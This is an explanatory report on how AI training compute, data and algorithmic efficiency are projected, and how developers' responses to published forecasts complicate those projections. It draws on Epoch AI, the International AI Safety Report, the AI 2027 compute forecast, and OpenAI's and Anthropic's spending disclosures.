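# Scenarios for AI compute, data and algorithms when developers respond to the forecasts

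## What drives AI progress, and what a forecast of it is

Forecasting AI progress means estimating what AI systems will be able to do at a future date, or when they will reach a given level of ability. One common method is to project the computing power developers use for training, the data they train on, and the efficiency of their methods. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) name these three inputs as the drivers of progress at the frontier in the second *International AI Safety Report*, an evidence review with over 100 contributing experts. All three have grown exponentially in recent years, which makes them easy to extrapolate.

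Forecasting this growth is difficult because people decide how fast much of it goes, and some of them read forecasts. Suppose a forecaster publishes a projection that the largest training run two years from now will use 25 times as much computing power as today's. A developer had planned for ten times. Its managers read the projection, conclude that rivals are about to outspend them, and order more chips. The projection assumed the developer's original plan, so the largest run may now be bigger than 25 times today's, or come sooner. Other readers could slow growth instead. An official might take the number as a reason for new restrictions, or an investor might decide that the cost is unreasonable and withdraw.

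### Compute, data and efficiency

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, test or run AI systems. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Training compute is the number of FLOP used to train one model. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks these quantities, gives about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, the largest run in its summary of known models. Training one model accounts for only part of a developer's compute spending, and Bengio and colleagues note that most of AI companies' compute spending goes to research and development.

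Data means the text, images and artificially generated material that a model learns from. Developers count text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

Algorithmic efficiency is how much performance each unit of compute yields. It doubles when the same result needs half the compute. GPT-5, for example, probably took less compute to train than OpenAI's earlier GPT-4.5 but scores higher on a range of benchmarks, which Bengio and colleagues count as a gain in efficiency. Researchers can measure such gains as less compute for the same capability or as more capability for the same compute, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates both.

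Effective compute is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a developer trained a model last year with 10²⁶ FLOP. This year it uses 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and its new methods need only a third as much compute for the same result. Effective compute this year is 3 × 5 × 10²⁶, or 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is what last year's methods would have needed to produce the new model. That is 15 times last year's figure. Forecasters often work in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten, because the contributions to growth can then be added. In this example, 0.70 OOM from compute plus 0.48 from efficiency makes 1.18.

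Anson Ho, who explains this definition in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), warns that the multiplication is valid only if a new method saves the same proportion of compute in small runs as in large ones, and that some methods don't. He also thinks much of the measured gain in efficiency comes from better data, such as filtered web text and synthetic examples. So the "data" line in a forecast tends to be a count of tokens, while improvements in their quality are counted as efficiency gains.

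### Why the inputs are worth forecasting

The case for projecting inputs rests largely on scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, data and training compute. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with as few as 768 and as many as 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and measured their loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next token. The loss fell "smoothly and predictably" as a power law. With a well-chosen model size, it was proportional to C^−0.05, where C is training compute, so ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11%. This held across eight orders of magnitude of compute.

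Training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter per token, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute must trade model size against the amount of text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended growing parameters as C^0.73 and data only as C^0.27, where C is training compute. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and concluded that both should grow equally, as the square root of compute. They tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher, which used the same compute but had four times as many parameters and about a fifth of the tokens.

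Anyone who accepted these results could forecast performance by forecasting budgets. The 2022 correction also raised the amount of data that a compute projection implies. A thousandfold rise in compute calls for about 32 times as many tokens on the 2022 exponents, compared with about 6 times as many on the 2020 ones. The weakest step in such a forecast is inferring ability from loss. Bengio and colleagues describe models whose skill at adding large numbers jumped sharply once users prompted them to work step by step, and a forecaster could not have predicted the timing of that jump from a smooth loss curve.

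### How fast the inputs are growing

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, has the most recent estimate for training compute. For data, Bengio and colleagues give an average growth rate, and an undated Epoch AI page gives a faster rate for language models alone. For efficiency, Bengio and colleagues rely on a 2024 study of initial training runs, while Ho offers a personal best guess that also includes post-training, the refinement of a model after its initial training.

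| Input | Growth per year | OOM per year | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, frontier language models | 5× (90% interval 4–6×) | 0.7 | 5 months | Epoch AI, with the interval from Epoch AI's summary |
| Training data, average | 2.5× | 0.4 | 9 months | Bengio and colleagues |
| Training data, language models | 3.7× | 0.6 | 6 months | Epoch AI |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2–6× | 0.3–0.8 | 5–12 months | Bengio and colleagues |
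| Algorithmic efficiency with post-training | 10× (80% interval 2–50×) | 1.0 | 4 months | Epoch AI (Ho) |

The compute figure is the most reliable of these, and also the one that most visibly depends on decisions. On Epoch's dashboard, the cost of training runs grows 3.5× a year and the performance per dollar of AI chips grows 1.49× a year. Their product is 5.2×, close to the measured 5×, although the two series cover different years. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of the growth therefore comes from decisions to spend more.

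If developers followed the rule of Hoffmann and colleagues exactly, data would grow about 2.2× a year when compute grows 5× a year. The 2.5× average is close to that, but the 3.7× figure is well above it, and the rule alone can't explain the difference.

Efficiency is the least precisely measured of the inputs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a rate of 3.2× a year (90% interval 1.5× to 6.8×), based on the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a science benchmark. At the high end, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a weighted estimate of 60× a year for how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. Ho himself calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Multiplying the 5× for compute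 by the 2–6× for efficiency gives growth in effective compute of 10× to 30× a year, and Ho's guess would make it 50×.

That multiplication treats the inputs as separate, which they may not be. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents experiments in which the savings from a better method grow with the size of the run. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. On the paper's extrapolation, two changes whose savings grow with scale, the switch to Transformers and the rebalancing towards more data that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, could account for most of the efficiency progress between 2017 and 2023. If so, a slowdown in compute would slow efficiency progress too. Ho takes the result seriously but points out that it extrapolates from experiments at no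 more than 10¹⁸ FLOP to runs at 10²³. He also notes that capabilities improved over the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, usually with a probability. A projection extends a trend or rule and is conditional on the trend holding. People often confuse the two. The *International AI Safety Report* states that if training compute keeps growing about 5× a year until 2030, the largest models could use roughly 3,000 times more than today. It also states that training compute could grow 125-fold by 2030 without running into hard limits on energy, chips or data. The first figure is a projection and the second is a statement about feasibility. Neither is a forecast, because the report doesn't claim that either will happen or give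 a probability.

A pilot study cited in the same paper asked forecasters whether AI progress will speed up so much that two years bring as much as the six from 2018 to 2024 did. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median probability of 20%, and superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records on other questions, gave 8%. When forecasters assumed that AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects, estimates rose to 18%. That figure is presumably the superforecasters', since the specialists were already at 20%.

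That supposition is a conditioning assumption, something a forecaster holds fixed while making the estimate. A scenario is a consistent account of what would happen if a set of such assumptions were true, and it need not have a probability. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, wrote four scenarios for AI in 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Bengio and colleagues reprint them in summary. The OECD considers all four plausible, and the summary gives no probabilities for them.

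Some analysts would prefer that decision-makers read forecasts as scenarios. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted largely by language models and then checked and revised by the researchers, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare forecasts read this way to the contingencies that defence planners prepare for without first agreeing on the odds. They also observe that an official who knows an event has a 20% chance still knows little about whether a given action would change that chance. They ask for forecasts of what happens under different policies and levels of investment, which take into account that the outcome depends on what people do.

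### Responding to events and responding to forecasts

A driver is any input whose path determines the forecast, such as spending, chip supply, data or research effort. It is exogenous if the modeller supplies its path, and endogenous if the model calculates the path from its other variables. For example, training spending is exogenous if the modeller assumes it grows 3.5× a year. Spending is endogenous if the model calculates it from revenue, for instance by assuming that developers spend half of this year's revenue on compute next year.

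A model with endogenous drivers can include developers who react to the state of the world, and there is plenty of evidence that they do. Epoch AI attributes the rapid growth of compute at OpenAI and Anthropic to their growth in revenue and funding. Bengio and colleagues expect that companies may cut investment sharply if it fails to produce revenue. Developers can also react to limits. Epoch AI projects that around 2027 training runs will reach about nine months, the longest that makes economic sense, and says developers could respond by training on more chips. They would have reason to do so even if Epoch had published nothing, because their own engineers can see what a nine-month run costs.

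A reaction to the published forecast itself is a different matter. An invented developer with revenue of $20 billion shows why:

- If it spends half its revenue on compute, it spends $10 billion, whatever any forecaster has written.
- If it also closes a quarter of the gap between that plan and a published forecast of what the leading developer will spend, then a forecast of $16 billion raises its spending to $11.5 billion, and a forecast of $24 billion raises it to $13.5 billion.

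A driver of AI progress responds to a forecast if it changes when the forecaster publishes a different number while other conditions, such as a developer's revenue and the capabilities of its models, stay the same. A forecasting model doesn't capture this response by making spending depend on revenue, because revenue is not the forecast. The model would need to take its own output as an input, which raises questions about accuracy that don't arise in ordinary trend projection.

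There is less evidence for this second kind of response. Sarma and colleagues assert that optimistic forecasts of AI attract funding and talent and that pessimistic ones may reduce investment. Their main historical evidence is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because chip makers knew that any company that didn't keep up that pace would fall behind its competitors.

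One case in AI falls between the two categories. Hoffmann and colleagues write that after Kaplan and colleagues published their power law, the field trained larger and larger models because it expected better performance, and that many of these models were trained on only about 300 billion tokens. Developers were acting on what a published regularity implied about models nobody had yet built, which is close to acting on a forecast. But the regularity was real, and a laboratory that had found it privately would have had the same reason to build larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues infer the influence of Kaplan and colleagues' paper from the order of events and the sizes of the models. They don't show what developers would have built without it.

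The same problem affects most attempts to use the record to tell the two responses apart. When revenue rises, forecasters raise their projections and developers raise their budgets, so the two will move together even if no developer has read a forecast. Developers also have private expectations, so a published forecast can change their plans only if it differs from what they already believed, or if it changes what investors, suppliers or officials believe and therefore what developers can do.

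## How training compute is projected

Forecasters project training compute either by extending the trend in the largest training runs or by estimating how much computing power a developer will buy and how much of it one run will use. Extending the trend requires only a list of past runs and their sizes. Estimating from purchases requires figures that developers seldom publish, but it shows which of the developers' decisions the projection depends on.

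### Extending the trend

Forecasters plot the FLOP of each large training run against its date on a logarithmic scale, fit a straight line and extend it. Epoch AI measures growth of 5× a year among the top five models, or about 10,000-fold since 2020. Continuing that rate from xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, gives about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest run of July 2026 and 1.25 × 10²⁸ a year later.

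Small errors in the estimated growth rate compound. Epoch's 90% interval of 4× to 6× a year becomes 16× to 36× over two years and about 1,000× to 7,800× over five. That range covers only uncertainty about past growth. A straight-line projection leaves out anything that might change the growth rate, such as a budget cut.

The result also depends on which runs the forecaster plots. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute. Growth of 5× a year would have meant an increase of about 56-fold. Both figures can be right, because the models trained with the most compute weren't always the best. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, used more than three times GPT-4's compute but didn't clearly outperform competitors' best models. Anyone who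 forecasts capabilities from the trend in the largest runs therefore assumes that the largest models will also be the best.

### Building up from spending

The alternative starts from an accounting identity:

Training compute = yearly spending on compute × FLOP per dollar × share of the year's compute that the run receives

The share of a year's compute that goes to one training run depends partly on how long the run lasts. A developer that puts 60% of its chips on one run for four months gives that run 20% of the year's compute. If the developer spends $10 billion on compute that year and gets 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar (both invented figures), it has 10²⁸ FLOP for the year and the run uses 2 × 10²⁷.

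The identity is true by definition, so a projection that uses it can be wrong only if its factors are wrong. The factors' growth rates multiply. If spending grows 2.5-fold in a year, FLOP per dollar grows 1.4-fold, and the product of the run's share and length grows 1.2-fold, training compute grows 2.5 × 1.4 × 1.2 = 4.2-fold. If the developer instead halves the share, perhaps to make room for more experiments, training compute grows only 2.5 × 1.4 × 0.5 = 1.75-fold. The developer's total compute grows 3.5-fold in both cases.

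If growth in the size of training runs falls from 4.2-fold to 1.75-fold and the old growth rates return the next year, the developer has lost only a factor of 2.4, or about seven months of growth at the old pace. A forecaster who sees only the sizes of the runs might conclude from the slowdown that scaling was ending.

Spending and FLOP per dollar have no fixed ceiling, but a run can't use more than all of a developer's chips, and run length is approaching the nine-month limit. Epoch AI's 90% interval for when it will reach that limit is 2025 to 2029. Epoch estimates that run length has grown 1.4× a year since 2020 and contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If run length stopped growing and no other factor grew faster to compensate, training compute growth of 5× a year would fall to about 3.6×.

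### Epoch AI's model counts

A regulator may want to know how many models will exceed a given amount of training compute, as well as how much the largest will use. To estimate the compute of each year's largest run, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) multiplies the cost of the run's hardware by the FLOP per second each dollar buys and by the length of the run. In the median case, hardware price-performance improves 1.3× a year, and run length starts at 100 days and grows about 13% a year.

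Epoch then estimates the training compute of models below the largest one. It takes the historical distribution of training compute, expressed as fractions of the largest run, and adjusts it to match an assumed number of models near the top. It draws as many models from this distribution as it expects developers to publish that year, and counts those above each threshold. The counts cover only "notable" models, such as those that are highly cited or state of the art.

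Epoch varies three of its six inputs between scenarios: investment in the largest training run, the number of notable models each year, and the number of models with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware cost of the largest run's cluster, 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models published a year, 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
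| Models near the largest run, 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |
| First model above 10²⁸ FLOP | 2029 | 2028 | 2027 |

In the conservative investment scenario, AI progress disappoints, developers finish the clusters they are already building, and spending plateaus. In the aggressive scenario, investors become convinced that widespread automation is imminent and expect trillions of dollars in revenue within a decade. Investors' expectations determine spending in these scenarios, but investment is exogenous in the model because Epoch sets the $1 trillion figure itself instead of calculating it from those expectations.

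Epoch also lowered investment in both the median and aggressive scenarios after checking it against electricity supply. The first version had $300 billion in the median scenario and $2 trillion in the aggressive one, and the power needed to train all the projected models seemed unreasonably high. The final scenarios still imply about 50 GW for training in 2030 in the median case and 700 GW in the aggressive case. Epoch expected all AI data centres to use around 100 GW by then, and it calls the aggressive case plausible but unlikely.

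Epoch describes the median scenario as continuing historical trends, with investment growing about 3× a year from roughly $3 billion at the start of 2025. But reaching $200 billion by 2030 takes only about 2.3× a year. Part of the difference comes from the cut after the power check, which lowered the projection from $300 billion. The original figure would have required 2.5× a year.

Epoch tested the method by using data up to 2022 to predict the number of new models above four compute thresholds in 2024, and was off by 5 models on average. With data up to 2019, the average error was 8.5. The test extrapolated training compute directly instead of rebuilding it from hardware investment, so it is weak evidence of how well Epoch can project spending. Epoch also left out interactions between the inputs, such as higher investment leading to better chips, and any effect of regulation on the number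 of models above a threshold.

### The AI 2027 compute forecast

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, starts from the world's chip production instead of one cluster's price. He wrote the forecast to support *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress becomes extremely fast during 2027. His unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the processing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The calculation has four steps:

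1. Chips improve 1.35× a year and production grows 1.65× a year, so the world's stock of AI compute grows about 2.25× a year, from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million by December 2027.
2. The leading developer's share of that stock grows about 1.5× a year, from roughly 5% at the end of 2024 to between 15% and 20%.
3. The leading developer's compute therefore grows about 3.4× a year.
4. The developer uses 40% of its compute for training runs until the end of 2026, and the proportion then falls to 20% by late 2027.

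The projected training runs end in May 2025, February 2026 and March 2027, and use 10²⁷, 4 × 10²⁷ and 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP respectively. Dean expects growth in training compute to slow after that, because AI systems will do much of the research and compute for experiments will become the bottleneck. He projects that experiments will take 35% of the leading developer's compute by the end of 2027, up from 4% in 2024. He considers steps 1 and 2 relatively independent of the *AI 2027* story, and calls his estimates of how the developer divides its compute "a best guess not an informed forecast".

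Some of these projections can now be compared with later estimates. Most of the estimates come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which draws on company disclosures and press reports.

| Quantity | Dean's projection, April 2025 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock of AI compute, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | About 20 million sold, of which perhaps 12–16 million were operating |
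| Leading developer's compute in 2025 | 1 million H100e on average | OpenAI grew from 0.4 million to 1.7 million during the year |
| Leading developer's compute spending, 2025 | $16 billion | $16 billion (OpenAI, press reports) |
| Leading developer's compute spending, 2026 | $40 billion | $50 billion (testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman) |
| Largest training run | 10²⁷ FLOP by May 2025, 4 × 10²⁷ by February 2026 | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest publicly known |

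Dean forecast total compute and spending well, but his forecasts for training runs were higher than anything publicly known, by a factor of two for the first run and eight for the second. Undisclosed runs may account for some of this, but the most likely source of error is the share of compute he assigned to training runs. Dean guessed that OpenAI used 40% of its 2024 compute for training runs and 4% for research experiments, while Epoch AI concluded from press reports that most of it went to experiments. They may define training runs and experiments differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

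### What power, chips and memory allow

However much developers spend, they can only use chips that have been made and installed. Making an AI chip requires a silicon wafer processed in a factory (a fab), high-bandwidth memory to supply the processor with data, and advanced packaging to join the processor and memory. The chip then needs a data centre and electricity.

Dean's estimates for chips date from April 2025. In 2023, AI chips used at most 3% of the output of the two most advanced processes at TSMC, the dominant manufacturer, so he expected packaging and memory, rather than wafers, to limit production through 2027. Capacity for both grew about 2.5-fold from 2023 to 2024, but suppliers were planning for about 1.6× a year after that. Dean expected them to reach 2×, then divided by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make, and settled on 1.65×. After 2027 he expected wafers to become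 the limit and production growth to fall to about 1.25× a year.

Production hasn't slowed much so far. According to Epoch's dashboard, the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5× a year since 2024. That growth includes improvements in the chips, so the comparable figure in Dean's forecast is 2.25× a year for the world stock, although stocks and sales can grow at different rates.

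Estimates of future power use vary widely, and the limit differs by place. Dean projected that AI data centres would need 62 GW worldwide in 2027. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) projects that the data centres of six large technology firms will use 239 to 295 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of only 27 to 34 GW. It assumes that the firms' sites expand by 15% to 35% a year, far more slowly than AI chip sales are growing. It also projects that data centres could take nearly half of Ireland's generating capacity by 2030 but less than a tenth of the capacity in Texas. A developer that can't get power in one place may get it in another, if it has time to build there.

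A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI. Getting power can take longer. *OpenAI被曝大幅上调2030年前算力预算支出* (秦, 2026), a Chinese news report, reports OpenAI's July 2026 announcement that it would contract with the utility Georgia Power for 3.2 GW, which will arrive in phases between 2028 and 2032. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* reports that Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing includes delayed power connections and chip shortages among its risks.

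These lead times suggest which limits a forecaster can treat as fixed:

| Limit | Over one year | Over three years | Over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres and power | Fixed, apart from sites near completion | Open for sites that developers start soon, if they can get a grid connection | Mostly open |
| Packaging and memory | Mostly set by expansions already under way | Open | Open |
| Fabs | Total fixed, though AI can displace other chips | Total nearly fixed, with less left to displace | Partly open, as new fabs come into use |
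| One developer's part of world compute | Partly open, through renting | Open | Open until the leaders hold most of it |
| Share of compute that one run gets | Open | Open | Open |

The last two rows matter because the largest run uses a tiny fraction of the world's compute. If 16 million H100e ran all year at 40% of their peak speed, as Dean assumes, they would perform about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, around 400 times what Grok 4 needed. The largest run can therefore be limited by a shortage of connected chips in one place, rather than directly by chip production. The notes *GPT 4.5* quote Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the compute for GPT-4.5 wasn't available in a single cluster and that OpenAI had to train it across several.

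Developers can also grow their compute faster than the industry for some time by taking it from others. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent a whole data centre, with about 300,000 H100e, from its competitor xAI. In a simple illustration from Epoch, if the two leaders start with 20% and grow a third faster than the industry, they double their share in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as total production.

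Money becomes the constraint at about the same time. Epoch expects capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, close to 1% of world output. Once the leading developers use most of the world's compute, training compute could keep growing 4× a year only if that spending more than doubled every year. Epoch thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. Forecasts for 2030 or later therefore depend partly on how AI affects the economy.

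### GPT-5 and the share of compute

OpenAI had increased training compute about 100-fold with each numbered generation of GPT. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, continuing that trend would have required around 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-5's pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text. But GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released earlier the same year.

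According to Epoch AI, developers typically spent 100 times more compute on pre-training than on post-training until about September 2024. New techniques for training models to reason then made tripling post-training at least as useful as tripling pre-training. For a developer spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training, tripling post-training costs an extra $4 million, while tripling pre-training costs an extra $400 million. Epoch estimates that the new techniques let a developer cut pre-training about tenfold, to $20 million in this example, and get the same performance. It stresses that these figures are rough and that the saving varies by benchmark.

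This explains how a smaller model could beat GPT-4.5, but not why OpenAI didn't apply the same techniques to a model as big as GPT-4.5, which should have been better still. Epoch infers from outside that OpenAI was short of time. Scaling up post-training takes experiments, which are slower and more expensive on large models, and high-quality training data that people have to design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were consistently better at coding, and many people had expected a "GPT-5" since late 2023.

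Epoch estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. If the 2024 money paid for GPT-4.5 and the 2025 money for GPT-5, and FLOP per dollar improved by the usual 1.49×, then research compute grew about 2.7-fold between them. For GPT-5 to use less compute than GPT-4.5, its share of the research budget must have fallen by more than a factor of 2.7. An analyst who forecast OpenAI's spending and chip prices perfectly but held that share constant would have overestimated GPT-5's training compute by at least the same factor.

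Epoch expected the break to be temporary. Post-training compute was growing by perhaps 10× every four months, and within about a year it would be as large as the rest of the budget. After that, developers could keep scaling it only by making the whole run bigger. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, unless a shortage of good data or training environments prevented it. It also said it was unclear whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a large model that generated its training data.

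### When the input is the developer's own plan

The quickest way to fill in the spending term is to use what developers say they will spend. OpenAI's figures for the period to 2030 have changed several times:

- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had spoken of up to $1.4 trillion for infrastructure. In February 2026 OpenAI told investors that its target for compute spending was about $600 billion by 2030, as Ekonomist's *OpenAI'dan 800 milyar dolarlık revizyon* reports from CNBC. Investors had worried that the expansion would outrun revenue, and the new plan was supposed to fit a projected 2030 revenue of over $280 billion.
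- In July 2026 the projection rose to about $750 billion because of new agreements with cloud providers, according to Mint's *OpenAI's Planned Cloud Spending Hits $750 Billion as Computing Efforts Ramp Up*.
- A presentation that OpenAI prepared the same month for a computing deal had about $856 billion for compute and infrastructure, and revenue of $350 billion in 2030. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, cautions that the February figure may not have included infrastructure, so part of the increase could be a change of definition.

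If OpenAI spends $50 billion in 2026 and its spending then grows at a steady rate, a total of $600 billion for 2026 to 2030 implies growth of about 45% a year, and $856 billion implies about 65%. With FLOP per dollar growing 1.49× a year, OpenAI's total compute would grow about 2.2× a year on the smaller plan and 2.5× on the larger, compared with 5× a year for the training compute trend. To keep up with that trend until 2030 on the larger plan, OpenAI would have to roughly double the largest run's share of its compute every year. That is a 17-fold increase in total, which is possible only if the share starts below 6%. A forecaster who takes OpenAI's plan seriously should therefore expect growth in its training compute to slow, or expect OpenAI to raise the plan again.

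In a statement that 秦 quotes, OpenAI describes a flywheel in which more compute leads to better models, which lead to better products, more revenue and more money to reinvest. OpenAI's spending plan therefore already includes a forecast of AI progress, because its managers decided what to spend by estimating how much revenue future models would earn, and those models depend on the spending. An analyst who uses the plan to project training compute, and then capabilities, partly reproduces OpenAI's assumptions. If the projection agrees with OpenAI's expectations, the agreement is weak evidence for either. Using OpenAI's revenue projection instead of the plan doesn't solve the problem, because it is based on the same assumption about future models.

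A published projection can influence the plans on which later projections are based. Suppose an analyst had used the $600 billion plan in February to publish a projection of OpenAI's training compute, cloud companies had read it as evidence of demand and offered more capacity, and OpenAI had then raised its plan to $750 billion. The analyst would treat the new plan as further evidence and revise the projection upwards, although the first projection had helped cause the change. The reported reasons for OpenAI's revisions are revenue concerns and new supply agreements, and whether suppliers act on published forecasts is a separate empirical question. But an analyst who sees only the series of plans can't tell whether the projection influenced them.

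Signed contracts are firmer than plans. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, so much of what it can use next year depends on decisions it has already made. Its longer-term commitments are harder to estimate because it redacted the total from the public filing, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* notes. That article cites one outside estimate of at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80% of it payable whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity, and another of up to $807 billion, which includes spending Anthropic hasn't firmly committed to.

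### What developers disclose

Developers also decide how much outsiders know about past runs. Of the 70 notable models in Epoch AI's 2023 data that involved a new training run, only 44 had known training compute. Epoch says frontier developers have been publishing fewer details. By May 2026 it had limited data on closed frontier models from after early 2025, and a July 2026 copy of its findings summary still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, a year after that model's release.

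Some developers disclose their total compute instead. OpenAI has published the power capacity of the data centres it rents: 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and 1.9 GW in 2025. Epoch converts the last figure to about 1.7 million H100e. A 100-day run at 40% of peak speed would have used about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP on all of those chips, 2.4 × 10²⁷ on 40% of them and 6 × 10²⁶ on a tenth. The power figures don't show what share of the chips a single run used, and neither does Anthropic's filing. The filing shows that at least two thirds of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use, but Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers.

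For 2026 models, it is hard to use estimates built up from spending and the trend in training compute to check each other. An analyst could compare the two when developers published the size of their runs. Now the most recent points on the trend line are often estimates that already assume what share of a developer's compute a run used and how long it lasted. The runs whose sizes are still known may also be unrepresentative. A developer has more reason to publicise a record-breaking run than to reveal that a small one was enough, which would bias the known sizes upwards, while secrecy about the very largest runs would bias them downwards.

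The 5× trend puts the largest training run in July 2026 at about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, five times the compute used to train Grok 4. No run of that size is known. Developers may have moved compute to other uses, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, or someone may have trained such a model without disclosing it.

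## How training data is projected

Larger training runs need more chips and more text. Developers can order more chips, but the supply of human-written text is limited, so forecasters usually estimate when developers will have used it all. The second version of the best-known forecast put that date four years later than the first, mostly because researchers had learned to make better use of existing text.

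### Stock and use

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated how much text exists, projected how much the largest training set would contain each year, and looked for the year when the two would be equal. With steady growth, the calculation is:

Years left = ln(stock ÷ largest training set) ÷ (growth rate of training sets − growth rate of stock)

The growth rates are natural logarithms of the yearly growth factors. Suppose the stock is ten times the largest training set, training sets grow 2.5× a year and the stock grows 5% a year. Training sets would then reach the size of the stock in about 2.7 years. Doubling the stock would add only 0.8 years, whereas slowing the growth of training sets to 1.7× a year, with the original stock, would extend the total to 4.8 years.

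Villalobos and colleagues combined five estimates of the amount of text of any quality. One multiplied the world's population by the share of people online and by an assumed 10,000 to 100,000 words per user per year. The combined estimate ranged from 69 trillion to 71 quadrillion words, a factor of about a thousand.

Developers preferred high-quality text, so the team estimated the amount of it separately. They counted the words in digitised books, scientific papers and public code, and assumed that these sources made up 30% to 50% of a good training set, as they did in three well-known ones. Filtered web pages and similar material supplied the rest. This gave 9 trillion words, growing 4% to 5% a year with the world economy. The estimate of usable web text was therefore based on the mix of sources that developers used at the time, and nobody had measured how much of the web was good enough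 to train on.

The team first projected data use by extending the historical trend, in which the largest training set doubled about every 16 months and had reached 2 trillion words. They then made a second projection by applying the square-root rule of Hoffmann and colleagues to expected training compute. In both projections, the largest training set matched the stock of high-quality text in 2024. The 90% interval on the historical trend ran from mid-2023 to late 2025, and the abstract gave the date as "likely before 2026". Text of any quality would last until about 2032 on the historical trend and 2040 on the compute projection.

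### Why the date moved to 2028

The 2024 version had a median year of 2028 and an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. Epoch AI, which published both versions, had raised its estimate of the usable stock from about 10 trillion tokens to about 300 trillion, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

Epoch attributes the increase to two research findings. Carefully filtered web text can train better models than curated books and papers, which raised the stock fivefold because the web is so large. Models can also learn from the same text several times without much loss, which raised the effective stock by another 2 to 5 times. Together, these findings account for a factor of 10 to 25 out of a total increase of 30, or between two thirds and nearly all of the revision when measured in orders of magnitude. Two more years of human writing, at the growth rate assumed in 2022, would have added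 about 10%.

Villalobos and colleagues listed better ways to extract good text from poor sources among the reasons the dates they projected in 2022 might be wrong. They expected this kind of change but could not quantify it.

Projected data use also depends on developers' choices. If developers follow the rule of Hoffmann and colleagues, 300 trillion tokens are enough for a run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. On the 5× trend, the largest run would reach that size in spring 2028. If the largest run stopped growing for a year, it would reach that size a year later.

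Many developers "overtrain", which means they use a smaller model and more text than the rule recommends, because a smaller model is cheaper to run for customers. Meta's Llama 3 70B used about 10 times the recommended ratio of text to model size, and Epoch AI calculated that overtraining by up to 100 times could maximise profits. Overtraining by 5 times would exhaust the stock by 2027, and overtraining by 100 times would exhaust it in 2025. Developers could instead enlarge the model while keeping the training set fixed. Epoch estimates that this could yield gains equivalent to 100 times more compute before performance levelled off.

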